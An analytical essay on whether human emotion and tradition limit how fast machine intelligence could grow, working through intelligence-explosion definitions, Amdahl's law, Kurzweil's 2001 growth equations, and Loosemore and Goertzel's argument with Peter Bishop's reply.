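# Do emotion and tradition limit how fast machine intelligence can grow?

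## What it would mean for a human trait to hold back machine intelligence

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that machines able to do AI research would improve themselves and each other at an ever faster rate, a process they call an intelligence explosion. The futurist Peter Bishop summarized one argument for it in a 2012 reply that appeared with Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. In a single sentence, he wrote that the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil expects explosive growth because machines would be free of a burden that evolved minds carry, "including emotions, culture and tradition". Bishop doubted the forecast.

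The question is whether feelings and customs slow human thinking, and whether the intelligence of a machine without them would grow at an accelerating rate. These are separate questions. A runner who drops a heavy coat runs faster, but does not keep accelerating as a result. Bishop's list also mixes inborn capacities, such as those for fear and boredom, with tradition, which people learn from others. Tradition includes the knowledge, conventions and habits that people pass on, whether or not the learner knows the reasons for them.

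### What makes growth explosive

The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and points out that the argument also requires a step Good left implicit, that the better machine must in turn design one that is better still, and so on.

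Good's definition doesn't specify a pace. A series of ever better machines could advance one step every thirty years and still satisfy it. Later writers included pace in the definition. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines an explosion as a rapid rise to far above human intelligence, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. "Rapid" is vague, and doubling times give a sharper test. In an intelligence explosion, machines improve machine intelligence so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so something that doubles every two years is not exploding, even though it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years.

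Ord retells a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and that they run on the computers they improve. When computing speed doubles, the AI systems also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Some limit would stop the process first, and the model is useful if it describes growth before that point. He also warns that there is no agreed measure of intelligence. Many models therefore track how efficiently AI systems use computing power, which is easier to measure but is not the same as intelligence.

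People who study AI policy often use a looser definition of an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years. A single jump in pace could meet this definition. If progress became twelve times faster overnight and then held steady, two years of advances would fit into two months, but the doublings after the jump would all take equally long. People living through it might not care, at least at first, whether the pace had jumped once or kept rising, but that difference determines whether the loss of a human trait would make growth explosive or only faster.

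### Why an evolved trait might get in the way

Anyone who calls emotion a burden on thought needs to explain why evolution has not removed it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives a way to look for such an explanation. It is about human enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes and other interventions that would take healthy people beyond normal functioning. Bostrom and Sandberg ask of each proposed change why, if it is an improvement, people have not already evolved to be that way. A revised version of the argument, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), is named after this challenge. In the original chapter, Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer.

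Natural selection tuned human bodies and minds to the life of hunter-gatherers, and the trade-offs that suited that life may not suit modern life. For example, hunter-gatherers had to notice things at the edge of their awareness to detect predators and enemies, but they had little need to shut out distractions. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that people may therefore be too easily distracted for long spells of abstract work.

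Evolution can also favour traits that conflict with what people want from life, because it selects for whatever leaves more surviving descendants. Anxiety, status envy and boredom may have been essential to survival and reproduction, but they make people miserable. This answer comes closest to Bishop's "emotions", but it supports only part of the claim. The harm Bostrom and Sandberg describe is suffering and lost well-being. They do not argue that an anxious person reasons more slowly, and such a person may reason rather well about some dangers.

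The remaining answer is that evolution could not reach certain designs. DNA codes for proteins, which must work in watery cells with weak chemical forces. Organisms were therefore unlikely to grow high-performance silicon chips alongside their neurons, however useful the chips would have been. Evolution can also get stuck when every small change would leave an organism worse off, even though a large one would help. The human appendix may persist for this reason, since a slightly smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a normal one. An emotion could in principle persist in the same way. The silicon example, which concerns materials, carries over to machines more surely than anything about feelings does.

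The challenge also counts against the burden claim. Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspicion when nobody can explain why a supposed improvement would have reduced fitness, because the existing trait may do something that nobody has understood. By the same reasoning, a designer who plans to leave emotion out of a machine needs to explain what emotion does for people and why the machine can manage without it. Tradition needs separate treatment because people acquire it by learning. Writing, for example, is only a few thousand years old, too recent for brains to have adapted fully to it, and readers rely on neural circuits that largely overlap with those for speech. Yet hardly anyone would think faster if they had never learned to read, even though this tradition is a poor fit for the evolved brain.

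### Four relations between a trait and a machine

Going from people to machines, a trait can stand in any of four relations to intelligence, and Bishop's sentence mentions only one.

The trait may be a burden that machines lack. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, as Bostrom and Sandberg report, and for most of human history the width of the birth canal severely limited the size of a newborn's head. Engineers who want a bigger computer have to pay for electricity and chips, but birth does not limit its size. If emotion and tradition are constraints like the birth canal, a machine gains by lacking them and loses nothing.

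A trait may instead perform a function that machines need in some form. A critic named Jenkins raised roughly this point against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* reports that Jenkins criticized him for not discussing what emotions contribute to human functioning. For example, a sinking feeling halfway through a job may prompt a person to try something else. A machine need not have the feeling, but it will waste a lot of effort if nothing else prompts it to change course. One candidate from machine learning is the value function, which learns to estimate, partway through a task, how well things will turn out from there. Whether it can replace what emotion does for people is an empirical question.

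Machines may also inherit a trait from human data. Good (1962) expected something similar in an earlier version of his idea, in which he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger one. AI developers have since done much of their teaching with text, and Chan and colleagues write that progress has relied heavily on internet data and on demonstrations by experts. A system that learns from what people have written can pick up their conventions, and perhaps patterns that resemble their emotions, without anyone intending it. This inheritance gives a new system a vast head start but can hinder it later. Chan and colleagues write that after 2028 new internet data will probably arrive too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress, and that experts may struggle to produce useful demonstrations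 for systems better than themselves. In mathematics and coding, developers have turned to training in which a model makes its own attempts and learns from whether they succeed.

Finally, a human trait can limit machine intelligence from outside, because people remain in the process. Even if a machine has no emotions or customs, the people who direct it do. In August 2026 humans still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that if its own programmers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development", meaning the step that sets the pace of the whole process.

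One trait can affect machine intelligence in several of these ways at once. For example, tradition can affect a coding system through the human-written programs it learned from and through company rules that require a person to approve its work. Training the system without human examples would remove the first influence, but a person would still have to approve the work.

### Speed multipliers and essential steps

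A trait that slows people down can affect growth in very different ways, depending on how it slows them. A speed multiplier makes all progress faster or slower by a fixed ratio. Suppose that machines work around the clock, human researchers work eight hours a day, and nothing else differs. The machines work three times as many hours, so a process that used to double every 24 months now doubles every eight. The doubling time then stays at eight months, so growth is faster but still exponential.

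A trait that slows digital researchers by a constant factor does not determine whether growth is steady or explosive. In Solomonoff's series, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series finishes within four years. If a trait halved the researchers' speed throughout, the doublings would take four years, two years, one year and so on. The series would finish within eight years, and growth would be just as explosive.

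An essential step, one that nobody can skip or replace, behaves differently because its own speed caps the speed of the whole. Suppose that every doubling in Solomonoff's series has to wait for a six-month review by people. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, one year, nine months, and so on towards six months. By the tenth, the machines' share of the work takes about a day and a half, but the review still takes six months. The explosion has slowed to very nearly exponential growth. Capability still grows fourfold every year, but making the machines faster no longer changes much.

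That example assumes that each round of improvement brings one doubling, but real rounds might bring more. Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. A loop that quadruples ability every two months has the same doubling time as one that doubles it every month, but its generation time is twice as long. Ord shows that if the generation time has a minimum, growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. It can still outpace any exponential if each round multiplies ability by more than the round before. So an essential step strictly limits how many rounds fit into a year. Whether it also limits growth depends on how much a round can achieve and how fast new ideas get harder to find.

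### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a formula for how much one slow part of a job limits the speed of the whole. It is named after Gene Amdahl of IBM, who argued in 1967 against the hope that many processors working side by side would make computers dramatically faster. *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* makes the argument in words, without equations. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed went on "data management housekeeping", which seemed to require one step after another. Amdahl thought that engineers might halve this share in a specialised machine, but very probably could not cut it to a third. The housekeeping would then limit the whole machine to between five and seven times the ordinary rate, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

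The modern formula follows from adding up time. Let a job take one unit of time, let p be the share of the work that somebody speeds up, and let s be the factor by which they speed it up. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part takes p/s. Hence

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a set of teaching notes, gives the same ceiling. The formula roughly reproduces Amdahl's range, since halving the 40 per cent leaves 20 per cent and a ceiling of 5, while cutting it to a third leaves about 13 per cent and a ceiling of 7.5.

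For example, suppose a research project would take people 100 days. If ten days of the work stay at human pace and machines do the rest 1,000 times faster, the machines' share takes a little over two hours and the whole project takes about 10.1 days. That is about 9.9 times faster, and the human-paced work takes up about 99 per cent of the new total. If only one day stays at human pace, the project runs about 91 times faster.

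| Share left at human pace | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Past a certain point, the speed-up depends mainly on how much of the work people still do. With a tenth of the work left to people, making the machines another thousand times faster would raise the speed-up only from 9.9 to just under 10. Giving the existing machines nine of the ten days of work left to people would raise it to 91.

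The law assumes a fixed job with fixed parts, and research is more pliable than that. When one kind of work becomes cheap, researchers can do more of it to make up for a shortage of another kind, for instance by running a thousand mediocre experiments in place of one that an expert chose with care. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this in an economic model. With unlimited computing power, the most research that people and machines can do together is

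L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks that machines can perform, and σ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, it can't do so at all, and the expression becomes L/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's ceiling. If people keep 10 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 times L when σ is zero and 100 times L when σ is one half. How essential a step is therefore depends on σ, but for any σ below one the ceiling stays finite as long as people keep some of the tasks.

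The ceiling can rise, because the human share of the work can shrink. Amdahl conceded that computer engineers had overcome one obstacle after another, but added that the remaining bottlenecks would not have been left if they were easy to remove. In the 2026 model, the process can stall even as productivity on the automated tasks soars, because the human-only share shrinks too slowly and the tasks left to people come to limit total progress. Emotion or tradition could hold back an explosion in this way only if some part of the work depended on it, machines could not speed that part up, and that part stopped shrinking or shrank too slowly. Chan and colleagues cite modelling in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research sets off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also say that nobody has the data to know which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how strongly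 those tasks would constrain the rest.

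## Kurzweil's 2001 forecast

Bishop credited the argument about evolved minds to "Kurzweil (2001)", which the reference list of Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter identifies as *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. In it, Kurzweil forecasts roughly 20,000 years' worth of technical progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of 2000. He reasons that both biological and technological evolution speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and expects it eventually to become too fast for unaided people to follow. He calls this the Singularity, but says growth rates would stay finite even then.

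### Sharing, memory and speed

Kurzweil argues that a computer that reaches human-level intelligence "will necessarily soar past it", partly because machines can share what they learn by copying it. A person who learns French cannot pass the skill to a friend this way, and the friend has to study just as hard. Kurzweil and his colleagues spent years teaching a research computer to recognise continuous speech by playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. Anyone who wanted the same ability on a personal computer could then download the trained patterns in seconds.

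The other advantages are exact memory and speed. A computer can store billions of facts perfectly, while people struggle to remember a handful of phone numbers. Kurzweil estimates that each connection between neurons performs about 200 calculations a second, about ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of 2001. Because the brain runs about a hundred trillion connections at once, this difference does not mean that a machine would think ten million times faster.

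Faster circuits make machines think faster, while copying lets new machines skip training. A country that wants twice as many physicists has to wait years while they study, however quickly its existing physicists think. Machines could avoid that wait by copying what one of them has already learned. The gain is large but comes only once, because when copying takes seconds, making it even faster saves almost nothing.

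In the forecast, progress accelerates because machines redesign themselves. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom one year would be like a millennium. They would make themselves even more intelligent and faster, until they achieved a century of progress in an hour.

### What Kurzweil wrote about emotion and culture

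The handicaps Kurzweil describes in the 2001 essay are physical: the brain's connections are slow, the skull has room for only so many, and people cannot quickly copy what they have learned. He never says that emotions, culture or tradition slow intelligence. His definition of human-level ability includes "understanding and responding appropriately to emotion", along with musical talent and creativity. He also predicts that a human mind moved to a computer without a body would quickly get depressed.

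Kurzweil's essay treats culture mostly as a help to machine intelligence. He expects machines to read all of the world's literature, and he writes that the intelligence that emerges will continue to represent human civilisation. He also uses tradition to explain why human technology accelerates. He argues that an animal's skill with tools soon levels off, whereas people record each stage of technology and build the next stage on it. This is cumulative culture, meaning tradition that improves over generations until it exceeds what one person could invent alone. In his argument about copying, Kurzweil does treat the slow way people pass on tradition as a weakness. Bishop may have had this in mind, but the complaint he reported was a different one.

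A passage in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) comes closer to Bishop's version. Kurzweil writes that some human emotional responses get the best out of intelligence in a limited and frail biological body. Future machines would have tougher bodies, so some of their emotional responses would need to be redesigned. For instance, a strong fear of falling would be of little use to a machine that a fall could not damage. However, Kurzweil is discussing changes to some emotions, and he credits the existing ones with helping intelligence in the human body. The passage does not mention culture or tradition.

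In the same chapter, Kurzweil writes that machines will escape biological constraints such as slow neural connections and "a fixed skull size". Bishop's phrase about the burden of evolved intelligence fits those constraints well enough, but his examples do not. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), Kurzweil predicted that machines would show the full range of human emotions within 25 years. None of these passages supports the claim Bishop attributed to him.

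In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also considers whether people could slow machines from outside through government regulation. He replies that regulation has had no measurable effect on the trends he follows. He writes that when the US government restricted funding for embryonic stem-cell research, scientists moved faster on alternatives such as turning skin cells into other cell types. This argument works when researchers have another route, but it is weaker against a rule that applies to every route, such as a required human review of all new AI systems.

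### The equations

Kurzweil's model of computing starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help people design the next ones. Together, these assumptions give

dW/dt = kW, and so W = W₀e^(kt),

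where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and k is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth. Knowledge doubles every 0.69/k years, and so does computing power. The loop is therefore not explosive, even though computers help to improve computers. If power rose with the square of knowledge, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's series. Kurzweil calls his own assumption conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects.

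His data showed faster growth than this. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed for the money doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To account for the shrinking doubling times, he adds N, the amount that people spend on computation, and assumes that it also grows exponentially, so that N = N₀e^(gt). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing power that people buy, which is N times V. Hence

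dW/dt = kNW.

Dividing both sides by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(kN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

The exponent itself now grows exponentially, which is what Kurzweil means by double exponential growth. The growth rate is kN, so the doubling time halves whenever spending doubles. Suppose computing power doubles every two years at first and spending doubles every ten. After a decade, computing power doubles about every year, and after two decades, about every six months. If spending levels off, N becomes constant and growth is again an ordinary exponential.

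All of the acceleration in this model therefore comes from the assumption that spending grows. Kurzweil's reason is that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, but his equations take the growth in spending as an outside input.

The formula he prints for this case is different:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t).

Ca, Cb, Cc and Cd are constants. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Its exponent grows with the square of time, which would be correct if spending started at zero and rose by the same amount every year. Kurzweil's algebra is wrong, but the double exponential he wanted does follow from his assumptions. If the growth rate doubles between year 10 and year 20 under both formulas, then by year 40 it is four times its year-10 value under the printed formula and eight times under the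 double exponential.

The model has no variable for emotion, culture, tradition or any other human trait. A trait that slowed the growth of knowledge by a constant factor could enter only through k, so even if Kurzweil had made the claim that Bishop reported, the trait would have been a speed multiplier in his own equations. Knowledge in the model grows with computing power and money alone, so there is also no essential step where a separate human task could hold it up.

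### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

The dated forecasts match another formula, which Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This one is a true double exponential, so the faulty algebra does not affect the dates. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

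Kurzweil estimates the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second for each connection. He forecasts that $1,000 will buy this much computing around 2023, that one cent will buy it around 2037, and that $1,000 will buy the capacity of ten billion human brains by about 2049.

A graphics card gives a rough check of the first date. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, or about $950 in 2001 money, not including the computer it plugs into. Its peak speed is about 8 × 10^13 calculations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia advertises about 1.3 × 10^15 for AI work, which uses less precise arithmetic. The forecast was too high by a factor of about 240 using the first speed and about 15 using the second. The second is closer to what Kurzweil had in mind,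 since he assumed neural-network calculations that cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional ones.

The miss looks smaller when measured in years. Kurzweil's curve reaches the card's speed in 2016 on the strict count and in 2020 on the lenient one, so the card arrived more than six years late on the first and nearly three on the second. Kurzweil points out that an error of several orders of magnitude shifts his dates by relatively few years, but that is true only while doubling times keep shrinking as the curve predicts. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years from then on, closing a 240-fold gap would take about 16 years. The Scientific American article moved the date to around 2020, which made the forecast harder to meet.

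Kurzweil treated hardware as necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, so a correct hardware forecast would not have shown that machines had reached it. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. Machines built that way could inherit the brain's emotional mechanisms unless their designers left them out.

### Chosen milestones and new technologies

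Kurzweil means his law to cover far more than computers. He supports it with a timeline of major events, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. The main objection is that people who draw up such lists know the recent past best. Suppose an author picks one event from ten million years ago, one from a million, one from 100,000 and so on. Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before, so the points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, whatever the real pace of change. A scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar line that ended in 1500.

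*Intelligence is not Artificial* gives the objection some historical support, arguing that most people underestimate progress in earlier centuries because they know little about them. Its example is thirteenth-century Europe, where spectacles, mechanical clocks, the compass, the blast furnace and paper changed millions of lives within a few generations. One such century cannot show that progress has not accelerated since, but it does show that a timeline can leave out a lot.

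Kurzweil replied in 2005 that the trend does not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis sorted the events into 28 clusters and got the same pattern. Combining lists removes any one author's quirks, but not a preference for recent events that all the authors share. The computing data are less open to this objection because speed and price are measurable, although someone still had to choose the 49 machines.

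Critics also object that exponential trends run out, as when rabbits in Australia multiply until they lack food and space. Kurzweil agrees that progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. He argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the overall trend continues. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

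Four successful changes make a fifth plausible, but they do not determine when it will come, and a delay would lengthen the doubling time while it lasted. Researchers with ordinary human emotions and traditions made all four changes, so the acceleration in Kurzweil's data began without the help of machines free of emotion and tradition.

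## Loosemore and Goertzel's argument and Peter Bishop's reply

Loosemore and Goertzel, who both do research on human-level AI, list things that might slow an intelligence explosion and try to show that none would stop it. Kurzweil, by contrast, forecast rapid growth by extending trends. Loosemore and Goertzel's essay appeared online in 2011 and became a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), together with Bishop's reply.

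### The starting point and the target

Loosemore and Goertzel's argument begins after someone has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Their one "absolute prerequisite" for an intelligence explosion is that the machine can understand its own design. A household robot might count as generally intelligent but be no use in an AI laboratory, so they date the start of the explosion to the day a well-qualified AGI starts work in one. Until then, they write, the depth and speed of human thinking determine the pace of AI research.

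Loosemore and Goertzel use 1H for human-level intelligence and argue for a rise to 100H or 1,000H. They admit that nobody has a scale for measuring this, so they mostly describe it as a rate of discovery 100 or 1,000 times the present human rate. They say that an AGI at 1,000H could go from high-school physics to inventing relativity in a day, if the whole gain came from speed of thought. A day is slightly too short. Einstein left secondary school in 1896, published the special theory in 1905 and finished the general theory in 1915. At a thousand times his pace, the special theory would have taken about three days and the general theory about a week.

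### Sandberg's list

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *The Wisdom of Nature*, posted the list to an email group in January 2011. He had come from a workshop where people held confident but conflicting views on how fast machines could improve themselves. He named seven possible limits: economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth (how much data can move between or within machines) and speed-of-light delays.

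The list includes no human trait, and Loosemore and Goertzel do not add one. In the chapter, they describe people mainly as the slow thinkers whom an AGI would replace, and they never claim that emotion or tradition made people slow. In one of their examples, human caution limits the machine from outside. A first AGI might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed very expensive hardware and its owners "were to move slowly", compared with two months if it ran free software on ordinary computers.

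In a 2011 LessWrong thread about the essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a commenter argued that distractibility is a human advantage. The noisy human brain wanders down routes that a perfectly rational thinker would have no evidence for, and some of them lead to discoveries. Another commenter replied that if such wandering helps, a rational thinker will allow for it. The reply seems right, since programmers can easily add randomness to a search. Bostrom and Sandberg counted the same distractibility as a handicap in abstract work, so its value may depend on the stage of the work.

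On growth and investment, Loosemore and Goertzel argue that a working prototype would attract all the money it needed, partly because governments would race each other as they did in space in the 1960s. They add that the economy's growth rate would soon become irrelevant. That can hold only for a while, because a field that receives 0.1 per cent of world output can grow a hundredfold by expanding to 10 per cent, but a second hundredfold increase would require the economy itself to grow.

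Hardware matters in Loosemore and Goertzel's account because it determines how many copies of the first AGI can run. If each copy needs a leading supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of these machines in a couple of years, but not a million. Loosemore and Goertzel expect this to slow only the early stages, since hardware gets cheaper and the copies would help to improve it.

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that limited bandwidth between machines would do little to slow AI research, because researchers can split the work into many parts and few machines would sit idle waiting for messages. Bandwidth inside one machine is harder to dismiss, because if every item in working memory had to connect to every other, ten items would need 45 connections and twenty would need 190. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that this could limit how deeply a machine thinks, but they expect its signals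 to become several orders of magnitude faster before the limit matters.

Loosemore and Goertzel's answer on the speed of light is sound for a thousandfold increase in speed. Signals in the brain take about a millisecond to pass from one neuron to the next. A machine a thousand times faster would need its signals to arrive within a microsecond, and light travels 300 metres in that time. The machine could therefore fill a large building without running into the limit.

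Loosemore and Goertzel also consider an objection that is not on Sandberg's list, that human thought may depend on quantum effects which ordinary computers cannot simulate efficiently. They reply that there is no evidence for such effects at the level that matters for intelligent behaviour, that other methods might do the same job, and that engineers could build quantum computers if necessary. The objection concerns whether anyone can build a human-level machine, and they assume in the rest of the chapter that this is possible.

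Software complexity and slow experiments remain, and the answers to these carry most of the argument.

### Falling back on faster hardware

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that a human-level machine that could not see how to improve its own software could develop faster hardware instead. They give the same answer about limits on bandwidth inside a machine. They distinguish faster thinking from deeper thinking, but count both as gains in intelligence, because even a human-level mind would achieve more at a thousand times the speed.

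The AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The economist Robin Hanson reports in *Hutter on Singularity* that Hutter isn't sure whether anything can be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to thinking faster, but is sure there is a lot of room for improvement overall. For example, a student who thinks a thousand times faster can finish a three-hour exam in eleven seconds, but still can't answer a question that needs a method she has never learned. If she uses the full three hours, she has 3,000 hours' worth of thinking to work out the method. Speed can therefore substitute for some intelligence if thinking alone can supply what is missing.

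The source of the thousandfold gain is also unclear. Loosemore and Goertzel justify it by comparing electronic circuits with neurons, but the first AGI would presumably run on electronic circuits already, so it would have any advantage they offer from the start. A later speed-up would need chips faster than the best then available. The chapter calls faster hardware a "mundane and reliable" route, yet processor clock rates had more or less stopped rising by about 2005 because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers turned to chips that do more operations at the same time. Those chips are useful for running more copies of an AGI, but less useful for speeding up a train of thought in which each step depends on the one before.

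Chip design may get harder too. A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that laying out circuits and managing memory involve problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. If finding the best layout for n components took 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more components in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. Faster hardware would then bring smaller and smaller gains in designing the next hardware. In practice, engineers settle for good layouts, which are much easier to find than perfect ones, and the commenter had come to think the barrier less serious than he once did. But he was right that the prospect of better hardware is not enough to show that machine intelligence can keep growing quickly.

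A more recent version of the fallback separates the stages of making hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a loop in which AI improves only software, a second in which it also improves chip technology, and a third in which it improves chip production as well. If the software loop is too weak to drive an explosion, one of the others still might. From evidence on diminishing returns, Forethought judges that progress is more likely than not to accelerate in the first two loops and very likely to accelerate eventually in the third. This supports the idea of a fallback, but the hardware loops depend on laboratories and factories, and therefore on the slow experiments on Sandberg's list.

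Even if the fallback worked, a single thousandfold gain would only make machines faster once. For an explosion, faster machines would also have to produce each further gain sooner. Loosemore and Goertzel expect this feedback but do not estimate its strength. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that such forecasts generally rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

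### Would two limits at once be a coincidence?

Some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how clever the experimenter is. Astronomers needed a total eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, and they didn't get good enough photographs until May 1919, three and a half years after he finished the theory. An Einstein who thought a thousand times faster would have waited just as long, enough time for him to do 3,500 years' worth of thinking.

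Loosemore and Goertzel answer that many slow experiments may be avoidable. A clever researcher might learn as much from a quick test on a tiny sample as from growing a whole silicon crystal. The history of DNA sequencing partly supports them. The Human Genome Project took thirteen years, ending in 2003, and a laboratory can now sequence a person's genome in about a day. However, developing the new instruments took years of experiments.

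More generally, Loosemore and Goertzel write that advanced research today is short of experienced scientists, and that companies complain about the cost of staff rather than the slowness of nature. If experiments were also running as fast as physics allows, research would have hit two separate limits at the same time, which they find implausible. They argue that with twice as many scientists, some would surely discover faster ways to experiment. They conclude that the limits on experiments lie "further up the road, out of sight".

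This shows that more or faster scientists would probably speed up research now, but not how much faster research could get before it reached its limits. Suppose slow experiments kept research from ever going more than three times faster than today. Laboratories would still be short of scientists, extra scientists would still help, and no coincidence would be involved. The same would be true if the limit were three thousand times.

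Amdahl's law shows why we can infer so little about a thousandfold gain from present experience. The table gives the speed-up of a whole project when part of its time is spent on experiments that nobody can hurry and the rest depends on how fast the scientists think.

| Share of time that nobody can hurry | Speed-up if scientists think twice as fast | Speed-up if they think 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
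| 10% | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 500 |

A research director who tried the first change would have trouble telling these projects apart, but the second change speeds up one of them fifty times as much as another. If scientists think a thousand times faster, research reaches 100 times its present pace only if the share of the work that faster thinking doesn't speed up is below about 0.9 per cent. Better methods can shrink that share, as Loosemore and Goertzel hope, but they need to make the case for particular kinds of experiment.

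The supposed coincidence is also less strange than it looks. A laboratory divides its budget between staff and equipment, hiring another scientist if that would add more than another instrument and buying the instrument otherwise. A well-run laboratory therefore ends up short of both. Companies also tend to avoid projects in which natural processes would be too slow, so the fact that they don't mention this limit proves little.

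Loosemore and Goertzel's conclusion is firmer than these arguments justify. Early in the chapter they warn that too many factors interact for anyone to reach a reliable conclusion, and that a tiny one might determine the pace of growth. Yet by the end they write that the move from human-level AGI to an explosion should not be "a subject of serious doubt". They summarize 1,000H as a thousand years of new science in one year, provided that experiments don't become a significant constraint, which is the point in dispute.

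### Bishop's objections

In his reply to Loosemore and Goertzel, Bishop leaves the technical details to others and looks for assumptions that could plausibly be false. He starts with self-understanding, writing that people don't understand their own design and may still not understand it after they have built an AGI. The machine might be a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Its makers and the machine itself might never find out why it makes the judgements it does.

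Bishop was right about the makers, since developers build today's language models as neural networks and can explain only parts of how they work. But people can improve things they do not understand. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes, by saving seed from the best plants. An AGI could likewise vary the way it trains its successors, test the results and keep whatever works. Bishop's objection therefore removes the "absolute prerequisite" but does not rule out an explosion. It also makes experiments more important, because a machine that works by trial and error has to run many of them.

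Bishop next objects that the first part of the chapter seems to be about a single machine. Teams of people would probably build the AGI, and AGIs would probably work in teams too. Loosemore and Goertzel can largely accept this, since they describe copying one expert AGI to get an "instant community" of collaborators as one of the main mechanisms of an explosion. Bishop also notes that they discuss communication between machines. A team does add work that a single machine avoids, such as dividing up tasks and checking that the results fit together, and some of it may have to happen in sequence.

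Bishop then complains that Loosemore and Goertzel are reluctant to define an explosive rate. He is right. They say that even a century-long climb to 1,000H "would still be an explosion of sorts", because people would have created intelligences that create greater ones. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings. Spread evenly over a century, that is one doubling every ten years, or growth of 7 per cent a year, far slower than the growth in computing power that Kurzweil plotted. Such a process would be new in history, but calling it an explosion doesn't specify its speed. If an explosion requires doubling times to shorten, the chapter's only argument for one is that better AGIs would help design still better ones, and the strength of that feedback is unknown.

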